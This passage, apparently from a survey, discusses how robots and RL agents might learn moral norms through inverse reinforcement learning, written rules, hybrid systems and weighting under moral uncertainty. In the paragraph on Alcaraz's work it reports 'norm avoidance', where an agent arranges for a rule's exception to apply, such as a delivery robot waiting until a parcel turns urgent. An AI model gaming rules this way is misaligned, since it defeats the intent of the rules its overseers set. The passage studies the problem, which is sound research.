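These are mild ethical tasks, in which the robots had to interrupt their journeys or keep out of people's way. Programs generated all the demonstrations. Guo and colleagues assume that the demonstrator complies with the norms, so a robot that learned from a rude waiter would learn to be rude. They also assume that the robot's actions cannot change the context. This is true of a guest's thirst or the weather, but not of a promise, which applies because the robot made it. The method therefore overcomes the objection about context but not the one about habit, and it covers only some of the norms that depend on the past.

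### Reasons and alternatives

Suppose someone opens a fire hydrant. The person might be putting out a fire, or cooling down the neighbourhood children during a drought when the city has restricted water use. Arnold and colleagues point out that our opinion of the act depends on why the person did it, what else they could have done and what they would have done in other circumstances. According to Arnold and colleagues, an IRL agent might learn what to do without learning why.

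A reward learned through IRL can be used to score actions the demonstrator never took and, with a model of the environment, to predict what an agent would do if circumstances changed. But many different rewards can fit the same demonstrations, so these scores and predictions are least reliable in situations the demonstrations don't cover.

The objection about reasons is harder to answer. An engineer can't tell from a penalty of 5 for pushing into someone whether pushing is wrong because it hurts, because it frightens people or because the city bans it. The reason determines whether pushing is still wrong if the person is wearing padding or the city repeals the ban. A designer can read a reward built from a few named features and add a separate feature for each reason, but a reward stored in a neural network is hard to inspect.

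Cooperation helps if the robot can ask questions, as it helped when people explained what they meant by respect. However, basic CIRL uses an answer only to adjust the robot's beliefs about θ, so it loses any reason that θ cannot represent. AIRL's classifier assesses only whether behaviour resembles the demonstrations. Arnold and colleagues note that you can help someone in pain by calling a nurse or by holding their hand. If all the demonstrators had called a nurse, the classifier would learn to give hand-holding a lower score, although both actions follow the same norm.

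### What written rules miss

The alternative to learning from behaviour is to write the norms down, which also has serious problems. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) compare the two approaches in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*. Rules are easier to inspect and regulate, but they are hard to define precisely and miss preferences that people hold but cannot state. Few people could write down how long to hold a door for someone who is still some way off, but most people manage it every day, and recordings of them doing it would contain information that rulebooks lack.

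Written rules also conflict. Tennant and colleagues cite an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot endangers its human colleagues by standing still, because moving in either direction seems likely to break one of its laws. Ranking the rules would let the robot act, but people disagree about how to rank them. Demonstrations can show how people resolve such conflicts, and a learned reward always gives the robot some way to choose.

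Some rules fail in situations their authors did not foresee. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) uses the well-known example of a ban on vehicles in a park, which would keep out an ambulance. It also imagines a rescue robot that must not allow anyone to come to harm, and so stops a bystander from cutting open a victim's windpipe to help the victim breathe. *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (Arnold and Scheutz) argues that the spirit of a norm often resists rigid interpretation, and that both logic-based and data-based methods have neglected this problem.

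Conduct can be a better guide than stated principle. A park keeper who says that rules have no exceptions may still let an ambulance in despite a ban on vehicles. Stenseke, in a thesis on computational morality, favours developing moral machines from the bottom up. Arnold and colleagues themselves accept that programming all of morality by hand would be unmanageable. They claim that IRL is insufficient by itself, which is easier to defend than a claim that behaviour contains no moral information.

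### Combining principles with learning

Tennant and colleagues recommend hybrids, in which people state some principles explicitly and the machine learns how to apply them. They describe three kinds:

- *Constraints.* A supervising program removes forbidden actions from the list before the learning agent chooses. If every action breaks a rule, it can offer a more relaxed list.
- *Written principles for language models.* In Constitutional AI, a language model judges answers against stated principles, and another model (or the same one) trains on those judgements.
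- *Moral rewards.* Designers turn a moral theory into a reward, and the agent learns through experience how to maximise it.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how a moral reward works. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. A selfish player does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. If the player's reward is instead the sum of both payoffs, the player will learn to cooperate, because cooperating earns 6 rather than 5 against a cooperator and 5 rather than 4 against a defector.

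These hybrids do not need IRL, but IRL could supply the parts that nobody can write down. In the speeding driver's case, a designer could forbid the car to exceed the limit and use the recordings to teach it everything else, such as how gently to brake. Olson similarly proposes giving norm-learning systems "moral guard rails". The car could still learn any bad habit that the designer did not think to forbid.

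Rules with exceptions need more flexibility than a ban allows. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) develops a system in which advisers representing different stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the law, supervise a learning agent by exchanging arguments about whether a norm applies. One adviser might argue that a car must not speed, a second that it is carrying an injured passenger, and a third that the injury is minor. The agent learns from the resulting judgements, and people can inspect the arguments behind them. A separate algorithm extracts such arguments from data so engineers need not write them all by hand.

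Exceptions create a new problem, which Alcaraz calls *norm avoidance*. An agent can learn to bring about the conditions under which a norm no longer applies. For example, if a delivery robot may use the cycle lane only when a parcel is urgent, it might wait in the depot until the parcel becomes urgent, without breaking the rule at any step. Alcaraz proposes ways to reduce norm avoidance and tests them in simulation.

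### When a reward-maximiser counts as moral

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* examines what would justify calling any of these agents moral. Metanormative theory is the branch of philosophy that studies the structure of standards in general, whether they concern morality, self-interest or belief. The paper treats an agent's task reward as its self-interest and argues that morality needs a separate reward function. On this view, a policy is moral if it is optimal under the moral reward, regardless of how well it performs the task.

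The Pac-Man agent that learned not to eat ghosts fails this test. Its supposedly ethical policy came from a reward that mixed game points with the intended moral penalties, so there was no separate moral standard to judge it by. The same criticism applies to most uses of IRL. CIRL and AIRL usually learn one reward for everything the person cares about, including saving time and sparing strangers. A robot may go round the bus stop for either reason, and the combined reward doesn't show which.

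The paper also questions whether a single number can represent moral reasons. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, but on the way you see a child drowning. You should save the child, but the promise still matters, which is why you owe your friend an apology. If saving the child is worth 100 and breaking the promise loses 5, the reward is 95, and that number doesn't show that you owe an apology. Using several moral rewards would keep the reasons separate. But if the designer ranks them in a fixed order, the agent cannot recognise that a promise might matter more than someone's welfare in one situation and less in another.

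A separate moral reward can still be wrong. In "Cake or Death", a thought experiment Abel and colleagues published in 2016, an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. The best policy is to ask which is ethical, then do it. If the answer is killing, the agent's true "ethical" reward for killing is 3, so killing is the moral choice by the paper's test. The test therefore clarifies what it means for an agent to be moral by a given standard, but doesn't establish whether that standard is right. Similarly, a CIRL robot that asks a person what to do will protect others only if that person's values do.

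### Uncertainty about moral theories

Designers who don't know which moral theory is right can give each one a *credence*, a weight that reflects confidence in it or the share of people who support it. Szabo and Modgil argue that these weights should change with the situation. In their example, a robot in a burning hospital can save either a patient or a store of insulin. The country is under blockade, so the insulin might save many more lives. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, starts with a credence of 0.6 and favours saving the insulin. A rule that the robot must help anyone in immediate danger has a credence of 0.4 and favours saving the patient.

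The robot has little time or computing power to predict how long the blockade will last, so the utilitarian case for the insulin is unreliable. One of the paper's methods multiplies utilitarianism's credence for that option by 0.1, which lowers it to 0.06, compared with 0.4 for the rule. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.13 and 0.87. The credences for saving the patient stay the same because the robot can predict that result accurately.

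Changing the weights separately for each option can make the robot choose the option that both theories score lower. In another version, one theory scores the insulin at 1 and the patient at 0, while the other scores them at 4 and 3. After the adjustment, the insulin's weighted score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2, and the patient's is 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61, so the robot saves the patient.

Szabo and Modgil accept this result and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Still, an action that is worse according to every theory the robot consulted is hard to justify. If the forecast about the blockade is unreliable, it would be more natural to lower the estimated value of saving the insulin than to change which theory gets more weight for each room.

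The initial credences still come largely from what people favour, so this method cannot show that a popular theory is correct. Szabo and Modgil also object to CIRL's assumption that people already know their values, since people often work them out by arguing. In their imagined example, an assistant helps Sally plan a holiday. When she leans towards the trip with the smaller carbon footprint, it reminds her that she usually puts good-value hotels first. She replies that cost matters less this time because she will hardly be in the hotel. Her past bookings would have pointed to the other trip. The exchange is only an illustration, and the system could influence the values it is trying to learn, as in the conversations about respect.
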